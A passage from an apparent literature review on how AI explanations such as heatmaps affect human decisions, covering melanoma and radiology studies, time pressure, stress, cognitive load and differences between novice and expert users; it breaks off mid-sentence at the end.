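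The sixth step gives each feature a number that a person can understand. If removing the beak lowers the probability of "goldfinch" from 0.80 to 0.60, the beak's weight is (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.25, or a quarter of the classifier's original confidence.

The labels could still mislead people. The phrases and outlines come from outside the classifier, so it might be responding to the beak's shape when the label says "yellow". Blanking out part of a photograph also creates an unnatural image, which may partly explain why the probability falls. The labelled maps are so far available only for convolutional networks. Elisha and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on tests of faithfulness and object coverage, but Kares and colleagues found that such scores do not always predict how useful a heatmap is to people.

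The best evidence on how labelled regions affect doctors comes from two studies of melanoma. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) argue that plain heatmaps encourage confirmation bias. If a map marks the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the AI used it, though the AI may have responded to a ruler or a pen mark in the same area. Their system detects features that dermatologists use, such as white lines or black dots at the edge of a mole. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of them, then names them and outlines where it found them.

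In one study, 116 clinicians tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in three phases. Their average accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's answers, and 73.2% with both answers and explanations, but the last increase was not significant (p = 0.34). The explanations made clinicians about 12% more confident in their diagnoses and raised their trust in the AI by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with more of the AI's wrong answers when they saw explanations (67.9% compared with 63.0%), although this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.126). Confidence and trust rose much more clearly than accuracy, as they have with many heatmaps.

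The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the AI's answers and then with explanations too. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). This gain is a little over 0.2 standard deviations, more than twice the average that Haag found for explanations of all kinds. But it is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist, and while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse.

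The researchers suggest several reasons why this study succeeded where the first did not. The new system showed only the explanation it was most confident about, while the old one listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. The AI was also more accurate, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust after every image. Designers could easily copy the shorter explanations, but the study changed all these things at once, so it can't show whether the shorter explanations made the difference.

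A more serious problem is that the dermatologists always saw the explanations the second time they diagnosed an image, so some of the gain may have come from practice or a second look. The researchers reply that doctors rarely recognise medical images they have seen before, but the research they cite is about radiology. Even if the dermatologists forgot the images, they may have learned how to use the AI.

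DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that adding explanations to an AI's advice sometimes did more harm than good in an experiment where primary care physicians and laypeople assessed images of skin.

Neither melanoma study had a group that saw only heatmaps or only the names of the features. An experiment that included both of these groups and a prediction-only group, and randomized the order of conditions, could show whether dermatologists need the outline, the name or both.

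## Do explanations still help under time pressure, stress and heavy mental load?

Most people in the experiments described so far could take as long as they liked over each case, but emergency physicians and pathologists with many slides to read usually can't. Time pressure might make a heatmap more useful, if a glance at it saves searching the whole image, or less useful, if the person has no time to think about what it means.

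### Three conditions that often occur together

Time pressure means having less time than a person would choose to spend. Stress is an emotional and bodily response to a demand that feels threatening or hard to meet. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its display place on attention and working memory, which can hold only a few things at once. A short deadline can cause all three, but they can also occur separately. A surgeon with a week to decide on an operation may still feel stressed, and a crowded chart can overload someone who is calm.

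| Condition | How researchers create it | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Countdown timers, bonuses only for quick answers | Response times, ratings of how rushed people felt |
| Stress | Money lost for mistakes, warnings of serious consequences | Ratings, heart rate, sweating, stress hormones |
| Cognitive load | A second task, harder material, a more crowded display | Ratings, pupil size, errors on the second task |

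The best-known rating scale is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Experiments on AI advice mostly use timers and ratings, and some ask only one or two of the NASA-TLX questions.

Time limits also vary widely between studies. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants had 15 seconds per scenario under low time pressure and 4 seconds under high. Other researchers treat a 60-second limit as time pressure because their task takes longer. Results from one setting may not apply to the other.

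### Why first impressions count for more

Stress narrows perception, so people deciding in a hurry are less vigilant, keep less in working memory and use less of the information in front of them, according to psychological research summarised by Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*.

Time pressure also strengthens anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information. Adjusting away from this "anchor" takes effort, and people stop sooner when time is short. An AI's answer can be an anchor. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had more time stayed less close to the AI's answer.

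Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. Under time pressure, checking one case also leaves less time for the next, which is another reason to expect people to rely more on the AI.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that some earlier studies found people relied more on automated systems when time was short, while others found they relied less. A study of how shoppers judge prices found that time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring.

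### Advice from an AI against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues asked laypeople to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, under one rule, an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needed tranquillisers, and under another, brain fog was a sign of low blood pressure. The best medicine scored 1 point, a medicine that worked but covered fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0.

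The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a short reason, such as "low blood pressure", which people could check against the rules.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked on these puzzles for 20 minutes. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's advice at once, and one saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mix of the three. About half the participants saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned orange and then red, but people could keep working after it reached zero.

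| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Overreliance here covers second-best recommendations as well as wrong ones.

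When people saw the advice first, the timers nearly halved the time they took and hardly changed their score. But people checked the advice less well with timers. Out of 100 recommendations, 40 were flawed, and people accepted about 16 of these without timers and 24 with them (p = 0.008). Much of this difference doesn't show in the score, partly because half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point.

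The advice also helped more under time pressure, because people working alone did much worse in a hurry. Compared with having no AI, it added 0.11 points per alien without timers and 0.23 with them. People in a hurry may therefore need the AI more while being less able to notice its mistakes.

The increase in value is less certain than the increase in overreliance. The groups without AI were only half as large as the others, and in an earlier experiment with 159 people, participants without AI scored no lower with timers (0.59) than without them (0.58). Overreliance on advice shown first rose only from 0.51 to 0.56 in that experiment, and the increase was not significant.

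In the earlier experiment, however, each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After one timed block, people kept working quickly even without timers. This made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare, so Swaroop and colleagues ran the larger experiment with separate groups. If the habit also forms at work, a doctor might keep accepting advice quickly after a busy period ends, but nobody tested this.

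Neither experiment included people who saw the AI's recommendation without an explanation. The results therefore show how time pressure changes the way people use explained advice, but not whether the explanation helped.

### Who benefits from answering first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by having them answer before they see it. Under time pressure, answering first reduced overreliance from 0.59 to 0.44 but took 14 seconds longer per alien, and average scores were similar.

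At these speeds, a person could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with advice first, scoring roughly 22 points, and about 22 aliens when answering first, scoring roughly 17. Advice first looks clearly better if many patients are waiting, but someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would score even more points in that time, and few hospitals would want their staff to work that way.

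The averages also hide differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups, "overreliers" and the rest, by how often they accepted flawed recommendations. People's behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half, but personality questionnaires did not predict it significantly.

Among participants who worked under time pressure with the random mix of help, overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. The other participants did about equally well on hard puzzles either way, and were faster with advice first. This suggests making overreliers answer first on hard cases and showing everyone else the advice right away.

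The rule is promising but based on little data. About 45 people worked under time pressure with the mix, so each group had just over 20. Swaroop and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and did not test the rule on new participants. They also found that only people who were not overreliers did better than both the AI and people without AI. This partly follows from how people were grouped, since anyone who accepts fewer flawed recommendations will tend to score higher. But the result mostly held when the researchers grouped people using the first half of the session and measured their scores in the second.

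### When hurry makes people ignore advice

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) reports a seemingly opposite result. Participants solved spatial reasoning problems and estimated quantities. They answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers separately varied how long people had to give their first answer and how long they had to reconsider it.

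People followed the AI's suggestions less often when they had less time to reconsider their first answer. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task. People tended to stick with their first answers.

Anchoring can explain both sets of results. Hurried people don't move far enough from the first answer, which is the AI's if its advice comes first and their own if they answer before seeing that advice.

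This doesn't explain everything. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, overreliance among people who answered before seeing the AI's advice rose slightly under time pressure, from 0.36 to 0.44. But those people were rushed at both stages, with 60 seconds for their first answer and 20 seconds to revise it. People may have less confidence in a rushed first answer and give it up more easily, but a rushed revision may make them more likely to keep it. These effects would work against each other.

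A designer who wants hurried users to rely less on an AI could therefore ask for their answer first and leave them little time to change it. But this would also stop them from accepting good advice. Cao and colleagues' result concerns how often people followed the AI, not how well they told right advice from wrong.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure on people who do the task for a living. Their 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Participants first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI two weeks later. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

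The AI showed its estimate, some typical examples and an overlay marking the cells it had detected. It was very accurate on about half the images and made large errors on the rest. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI significantly reduced the pathologists' errors. As with the aliens, it seemed to help more under time pressure (3.1 points, compared with 1.8 without it), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

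To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how far each estimate had moved towards the AI's:

$$w = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - I| + |F - A|}$$

Here $I$ is the pathologist's estimate alone, $A$ is the AI's estimate and $F$ is the pathologist's final estimate. A value of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means that they adopted its estimate. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This change is small: if a pathologist estimated 20% alone and the AI estimated 40%, these averages would give final estimates of 29.6% and 30.8%.

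Some of the change in $w$ may not be a change in reliance. The pathologists' own estimates were less accurate under the countdown, and probably less consistent. If someone's estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, $|F - I|$ grows and so does $w$, even if the person pays no more attention to the AI. A group that repeated the task without the AI would show how much of $w$ comes from this variation.

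The researchers also counted serious changes of mind, where a pathologist's estimate crossed the 25% of tumour cells that one common DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 assessments with the AI, a pathologist moved from the correct side of this threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29, good advice corrected a mistake. So although the AI made estimates more accurate on average, slightly more of these switches were wrong than right.

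Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in each condition. But the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases. They also note that a countdown only imperfectly imitates the pressure in a laboratory, which usually comes from the number of cases waiting.

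### Heatmaps against the clock

Every pathologist who saw the AI's estimate also saw its explanations, so the experiment can't show what the explanations added. Very few experiments compare advice with and without a heatmap under time pressure. Greinecker's (2025) master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, describes one.

Greinecker showed 239 people pictures from *Where's Waldo?*, puzzles in which the reader looks for one man in a crowded scene. An AI advised them on whether Waldo was in the picture. One group saw only this advice. The others also saw the AI's confidence, a mock-up of a LIME heatmap, or both. Half of the decisions had a time limit.

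The time limit made people less accurate, less confident and more likely to follow the AI. The heatmaps made people faster and also more likely to follow the AI, but no more accurate. This result counts against Müller's theory that heatmaps help when the difficulty lies in knowing where to look, since few tasks seem to fit that description better.

The types of advice people followed more often help explain this. Heatmaps mainly increased agreement with the AI when it correctly said Waldo was there and when it wrongly said he wasn't. A person can confirm that Waldo is there by looking at the marked spot, but no marked spot can prove he is absent, so the person has to search the rest of the picture or trust the AI. Greinecker warns that a doctor might likewise accept an AI's wrong suggestion that a patient has no tumour.

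These results show the effects of heatmaps and time limits separately, so they don't establish that heatmaps mislead people more under time pressure. The heatmaps were also mock-ups, and maps from a real classifier might mark the right place more or less accurately.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested LIME highlighting, a text equivalent of a heatmap that marks the words that influenced an AI. They asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people are right about 55% of the time. Participants answered, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group saw the advice alone, one also saw the highlighting, and one saw a written explanation by ChatGPT. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews they saw.

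For a third of the reviews, people earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 without a limit, so they hurried more than they had to. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision".

With word highlighting, time pressure made people less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and less likely to keep their own when the AI was wrong. The same happened with the written explanations, where both declines were significant (p < 0.01). People seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith attribute the declines to people relying more on the AI, but greater reliance should have made them accept more of its right answers.

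The written explanations were the most useful kind when people were not in a hurry, but time pressure removed their benefit for reliance. This makes sense if the benefit came from reading them carefully. ChatGPT could also argue equally fluently for either answer, so a hurried reader had little chance of spotting a bad argument.

Other conclusions about heatmaps under time pressure have to come from studies of other kinds of explanation. Swaroop and colleagues found that hurried people accept more bad advice when they see it first. This probably applies to heatmaps too, because it concerns the advice more than the form of the explanation. They also found that accuracy hardly falls, but this is much less likely to apply to heatmaps. Their participants could check the AI's reason against written rules, while a surgeon can't tell from a heatmap over a brain tumour whether the AI has graded it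 correctly. In Carlile and colleagues' deployment, emergency physicians used coloured maps under real pressure, but nobody checked whether their decisions improved.

### Higher stakes

In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, people accepted fewer of an AI's wrong answers when they could earn more money. Later experiments with higher stakes have been less encouraging.

Haduong and Smith told participants that each wrong answer on some reviews would cost them 80 cents. People then spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The effect of the threat of losing money depended on the type of explanation. People with word highlighting became better at accepting correct advice, though no better than people who had no explanation and no threat. People with written explanations became worse at both accepting correct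 advice and rejecting wrong advice.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) used images instead of text and gave no explanations. The 52 participants looked at pictures of creatures made of blocks and decided whether each one had a bone disease, first alone and then with an AI that was correct on 28 of the 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other group read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, but needed higher accuracy to keep the bonus.

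Johnson expected the second group to check the AI more carefully. They took longer to make their diagnoses, but they were no more accurate and made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. When the stakes were low, people who spent longer on an image were more likely to keep a correct answer that the AI contradicted, but this pattern weakened or reversed when the stakes were high.

Johnson suggests that people who can't confirm their own judgement may defer to the AI when a mistake would have serious consequences, perhaps because this lets them share the responsibility. In the maze experiment, the explanation let people see whether the AI's answer was wrong, so extra effort helped. Johnson's participants had only the image and the AI's answer, which may be why the results differed.

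The experiment was small, however, and participants may not have felt much difference in the stakes. When Johnson asked how important the diagnoses were, the median answer in both groups was 5 out of 5. A game with a bonus is also very different from work on a ward, where mistakes can harm patients and end careers.

### Explanations that add to the load

An explanation is one more thing to look at, so it can create some of the load it is meant to relieve. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied this with 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. After a stage without AI, the clinicians went through four more stages with ten images each:

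1. the AI's diagnosis alone
2. the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three options
3. the same information with the suspected tumour marked on the image
4. the same again, with separate markings for areas of high and low confidence.

After each stage, the clinicians rated their mental demand and stress on a five-point scale, using two questions from the NASA-TLX. Mental demand did not change significantly at any stage. Stress was higher in all three stages with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone, but only the 0.39-point increase in the third stage was significant (p = 0.015).

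Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that complicated explanations can be a strain. Their figures only partly support this, because stress rose by a smaller and non-significant amount (0.21 points) in the fourth stage, which had the most detailed explanations. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness or growing familiarity may have affected the ratings. Marking a suspected tumour might also be stressful because it makes the clinician worry about missing a cancer, rather than because the marking is hard to understand.

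The experiment also provides little evidence on whether detailed explanations reduce accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues' review says Rezaeian and colleagues found that they do, but the analysis in Rezaeian and colleagues' paper compares accuracy by how confident the AI was, not by the level of detail. Clinicians were 1.5 percentage points less accurate when the AI was at least 90% confident than when they saw no confidence score (p = 0.020). The researchers suspect that clinicians trusted the high-confidence answers too much.

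Explanations can also reduce mental load. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications with different kinds of AI help. Counterfactual explanations, which show what would reverse the AI's decision, were harder to understand than the others but improved accuracy overall. When the AI was right, they also reduced cognitive load and made people more likely to follow it.

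Low mental load is not always a good sign, though. Cau and Spano also found that people reported less load and followed the AI more when its confidence was very high. Some of them may have found the decision easier because they had stopped making it themselves. A designer who relied on load ratings alone couldn't tell whether this had happened or the explanation was clear.

COGAM, a method that Abdul and colleagues introduced in 2020, reduces mental load by making explanations less detailed. It works with models that add up a separate curve for each factor, such as the effects of a house's size and age on its price. A user reads a value from each curve and adds the values together, which gets harder as the curves bend more. According to *Incremental XAI* (2024), COGAM counts the visual chunks a person has to take in, then replaces some curves with straight lines and smooths others. This makes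 the explanation easier to follow but less accurate.

*Incremental XAI* criticises such methods for optimising one explanation at a time, although people can build up knowledge over many. It also warns that leaving out factors limits what an explanation can express, and that people lose trust in explanations that are too simple. A radiologist who uses the same system every day might learn its details gradually and need only a brief reminder when busy.

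COGAM's way of counting doesn't transfer directly to heatmaps, which have no curves to simplify. A single heatmap probably places little demand on memory. Working out why the marked area matters is harder, and a simpler picture would not make that easier.

People may not read even a short explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised to find that participants in their online study often spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail.

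People also need time to act on even a simple message. *Timing Matters*, by Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, describes a game in which 17 players saw a brief cue for which colour of coin to collect. They took 2.58 seconds on average to respond. Under a four-second limit, that would leave less than a second and a half to look at the image and decide whether the AI was right.

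## Do novices and experts need different explanations?

A radiologist and a first-year student can learn different things from the same heatmap of a broken wrist. The radiologist may already have seen the fracture it marks, while the student may not know what a fracture looks like in a wrist. A developer who has never studied anatomy might learn nothing about the wrist but notice that the map is too coarse to show a hairline crack.

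Novices and experts differ in two kinds of knowledge. Domain expertise is skill in the subject of the decision, such as radiology, and AI expertise is skill in building or analysing AI models. Someone can have either without the other, so a result about "experts" in one study may not apply to the "experts" in another.

Few of the heatmap experiments in Müller's review recruited experts. Only one examined whether domain expertise changes a heatmap's effect, and two examined whether AI expertise does. Much of the evidence on expertise therefore comes from studies of other kinds of explanation.

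### Why help for beginners can burden experts

Research on teaching suggests that novices and experts need different help. In experiments with trainee electricians in the 1990s, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues found that beginners learned more from wiring diagrams with written explanations, while more experienced trainees learned more from the diagrams alone. This is an example of the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can become useless or even harmful as people gain knowledge.

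The usual explanation is that working memory is limited. A beginner has little knowledge for making sense of the material, so the guidance supplies it. An expert already has that knowledge but still has to read the guidance and fit it to what they know, which leaves less attention for the task.

Heatmaps might have the same effect, but only in part. A radiologist who already knows where the fracture is doesn't need a heatmap to find it, but may still learn from it which part of the X-ray the AI used. The teaching experiments also measured how much people learned, whereas most experiments with AI advice measure how well people decide the case in front of them.

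### What would justify different explanations

Novices and experts may prefer different explanations, and they may perform differently when they see the same one. Designers often cite both as reasons to match explanations to expertise, but neither shows that matching helps people make better decisions.

Suppose beginners are right 70% of the time with a heatmap and 64% with a written explanation, while experts are right 85% and 84% of the time. The heatmap's advantage is six points for beginners and one point for experts. Statisticians call the difference between these two advantages an interaction:

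$$(70 - 64) - (85 - 84) = 5$$

Matching explanations to expertise can help only if the best explanation differs between novices and experts. That requires an interaction between explanation type and expertise, but an interaction doesn't guarantee it. In this example, the heatmap is better for both groups, so a designer should show it to everyone.

Now suppose that experts are right 88% of the time with the written explanation. Each group then does best with a different explanation. Let $q$ be the share of users who are beginners, $d_B$ the beginners' advantage with the heatmap, and $d_E$ the experts' advantage with the text. Compared with giving everyone whichever single explanation works better on average, matching gains

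$$\min\big(q\,d_B,\ (1-q)\,d_E\big)$$

With equal numbers of beginners and experts, this is the smaller of 3 and 1.5, so matching raises average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

Interactions are also hard to detect, because researchers estimate them by subtracting one group's result from the other's, which adds the noise in the two results together. When they estimate an overall effect, they average the two results, which cancels out some of the noise. With two equal groups, they need about four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect an overall effect of the same size.

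### Heatmaps for more and less skilled readers of X-rays

*Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024) is the only study of domain expertise in Müller's review. Doctors looked for fractures in 18 X-rays of vertebrae with the help of class activation maps, the family of heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM. The researchers varied two features that designers usually choose by habit.

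The heatmaps differed in the layer of the network that supplied them and in their colours. Maps from a lower layer marked smaller, more specific landmarks in the bone. Some maps used the conventional colours, which have the same meaning whatever the AI's answer. Others used red or blue to show whether the AI had found a fracture, an idea from a doctor in an earlier study.

According to Müller, more expert radiologists did better with the finer maps and less expert ones with the conventional colours. Famiglini and colleagues also write that the finer maps especially helped experienced physicians, but they report that conventional colours led to higher accuracy in all groups.

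On either account, a fine-grained map in conventional colours would suit everyone. The groups may have differed in which feature mattered more, but neither did better with coarse maps or with the new colours. The groups must have been very small, since Ud Din and colleagues report that the study had only 16 clinicians.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, which compared radiologists with physicians who don't specialise in reading X-rays. Participants diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that came with or without markings on the image. The researchers described the advice as coming from either an AI or a human. There were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, according to Veterinary View Box's *The impact of explainable AI on non-expert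 x-ray interpreters*.

Accuracy was highest when the advice had markings and the label "AI". The effects differed in size between radiologists and physicians without radiology training, and Gaube and colleagues conclude that the physicians without this training benefited considerably. This is some of the best evidence that the value of an explanation depends on domain expertise. But it doesn't show that radiologists need a different explanation, because the study only compared markings with no markings.

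All of the advice was also correct, so the markings may have helped simply by making people more willing to agree with it. In the 2024 experiment with 220 physicians, boxes on chest X-rays made people agree with an AI more readily whether or not it was right.

### Student and qualified radiographers

The results differ when the AI is often wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Radiographers take X-rays, and in Britain some also interpret them. Each participant received three examinations, chosen at random from 21. They judged each image first without AI help and again after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap. At the end of each examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis and its level of certainty.

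The AI had done well on its test images but was right about only 12 of these 21 examinations. The table shows average accuracy.

| | Before any AI help | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all examinations | 49.9% | 45.6% | 54.3% |
| Qualified, all examinations | 57.4% | 57.5% | 64.9% |
| Students, abnormal examinations | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Qualified, abnormal examinations | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |

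On abnormal examinations, the heatmap significantly lowered the combined accuracy of students and qualified radiographers (p = 0.015). Students' accuracy fell by almost 13 percentage points and radiographers' by about four. Students also reported changing their minds after seeing the heatmap more often than radiographers did, in 23.5% of cases compared with 14.3% (p = 0.023).

Rainey and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. They do not report a test of whether the heatmap harmed students more, so the contrast between 13 and four points is only suggestive. Many participants used phones or home computers, and the students' accuracy before any help was no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The later rise in accuracy may not be entirely due to the AI's diagnosis, because by then participants had seen every image in the examination.

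These findings and Gaube and colleagues' may both arise because people with less domain expertise have less knowledge to weigh against the AI's advice, so it influences them more. That helps when all the advice is correct but is dangerous when much of it is wrong. Among the radiographers, students and qualified staff gained about equally from all the AI's help when it was right (13.0 and 14.7 points), but students lost more when it was wrong (9.6 points, compared with 4.3 for qualified staff).

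If this is the reason, beginners need protection from bad advice more than a clearer explanation of it. The expertise reversal effect doesn't cover this problem, because it concerns teaching, where the guidance is normally correct.

### Recognising errors in unfamiliar material

Comparing novices with experts is difficult because the two groups usually also differ in age, confidence and experience with computers. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, avoided this problem by testing the same 96 English speakers on familiar Arabic numerals and on unfamiliar numerals from Kannada, an Indian language. A network classified handwritten digits in both scripts. With each answer, participants saw three similar images from the training data as an explanation, then rated whether the answer was correct.

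| | Familiar digits | Unfamiliar digits |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the network's right answers | almost 100% | 90% |
| Recognised the network's errors | 77% | 43% |
| Time spent on each error | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

Participants saw a printed model of every digit before they began, so they could compare shapes in both scripts. But they lacked a sense of how much a Kannada digit can vary before it becomes a different one. Anyone used to Arabic numerals knows that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and that an 8 has a closed loop at the top. Three similar examples were apparently not enough to teach such limits for Kannada.

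People nevertheless rated the examples as fairly helpful when the network was wrong about an unfamiliar digit (3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for errors on familiar digits). Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two scripts either. People without domain expertise may therefore not notice when an explanation fails to reveal an error.

The experiment shows that people perform differently with the same explanation. Because all participants saw examples throughout, it doesn't show whether the examples helped or whether another kind of explanation would have worked better. An earlier experiment that Ford and Keane describe included people who saw no explanations, but it used only familiar digits. In that experiment, the examples made the network's errors seem less wrong, although people still recognised them as errors.

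*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared several types of explanation on two tasks. People felt they knew more about predicting whether a criminal defendant would reoffend than about predicting which trees grow on a piece of land. On the reoffending task, scores showing how much each feature contributed met more of the researchers' goals, which included helping people understand the model and judge when to trust it. On the forest task, many explanations met none of these goals.

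This suggests that people need some knowledge of a subject before they can use an explanation. If an explanation shows that elevation counted heavily towards an AI's prediction of spruce, a person who doesn't know where spruce grows can't tell whether that makes sense. But the tasks differed in other ways too, and people who feel knowledgeable about reoffending may not be able to predict it.

Another option is to give novices the knowledge they lack. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which people without financial expertise chose investments with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who were also told why each factor matters to an investment made fewer risky choices, sometimes against the AI's advice, and trusted the AI less. Unlike a heatmap, this information would have been useful even without a prediction from the AI.

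### Experts who overrule good advice

Domain experts can make the opposite mistake and reject advice that is better than their own judgement. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise might acknowledge the student's effort, for example, rather than just saying "good job". GPT-4 suggested answers, and the researchers selected cases so that it was right 80% of the time. It explained its answers by giving written reasons, highlighting the relevant words, or both.

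| What people saw | Tutors' accuracy | Others' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| AI's answer only | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Plus written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Plus highlighting | 70.7% | 76.2% |
| Plus both | 72.9% | 76.8% |

Across all conditions, tutors rejected more of the AI's right answers than the other participants (19.5% compared with 13.1%) and accepted fewer of its wrong ones (66.0% compared with 74.4%). These averages include the condition without AI, where the researchers counted errors the same way. The AI was usually right, so people who followed it more scored higher. Participants could do well without an explanation, since accepting every answer would have given them 80% accuracy.

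If the small differences in the table are reliable, giving everyone both explanations is better than choosing one for each group. Compared with the AI's answer alone, both explanations together added 2.6 points for each group. Written reasons alone added 2.3 points for tutors and 0.6 for the others, whereas highlighting alone added 0.4 points for tutors and 2.0 for the others, so matching the explanation to the group seems to help when only one is shown.

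The differences may also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues found no significant interaction between group and having AI help (p = 0.341), and they report no test of an interaction between group and type of explanation. The groups' accuracy differed significantly with highlighting (a gap of 5.5 points) and not with written reasons (2.2 points), but the difference between those gaps could still be mostly noise.

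As in other studies, written reasons led participants as a whole to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, with no significant effect on accuracy. Both kinds of explanation also increased the time per judgement, from about six or seven seconds to between ten and thirteen.

The tutors' expertise in this task is doubtful. Without AI, they were no more accurate than the other participants. They were 22 years old on average, and everyone had just completed the same short training on effective praise. The tutors may have had the confidence of experts without the greater skill, in which case their scepticism would have hurt their decisions. But this is little evidence about radiologists who are better than the AI on some cases.

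Experts may also react differently to an AI's early mistakes. In a study by Nourani and colleagues, summarised by Ford and Keane, domain experts trusted a system less if they saw it make errors at the start, whereas novices overestimated its accuracy whatever order the errors came in. A sceptical expert may therefore be responding sensibly to early errors. Individuals within each group also vary, as Swaroop and colleagues found when they separated people who habitually rely too much on AI from other users.

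### Air traffic controllers' preferences and mental effort

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié et al., 2025) is one of the few studies that tested whether the effect of an explanation depends on domain expertise. The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors with long experience as controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed changes to flight paths to keep aircraft apart. In one condition, participants saw only the proposed solution. In the other, they also saw a map of the alternatives the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red.

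The researchers call this a heatmap, but unlike a Grad-CAM map, it shows what would happen if an aircraft took another route. For instance, a controller can use it to check whether a plane could turn left instead of right.

In interviews, students generally preferred the heatmap for its clarity. The experts favoured the plain solution and worried that the heatmap would clutter the display and hide important information. These preferences are consistent with the expertise reversal effect.

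The measurements did not show the same split. Cartocci and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brain and calculated mental workload as

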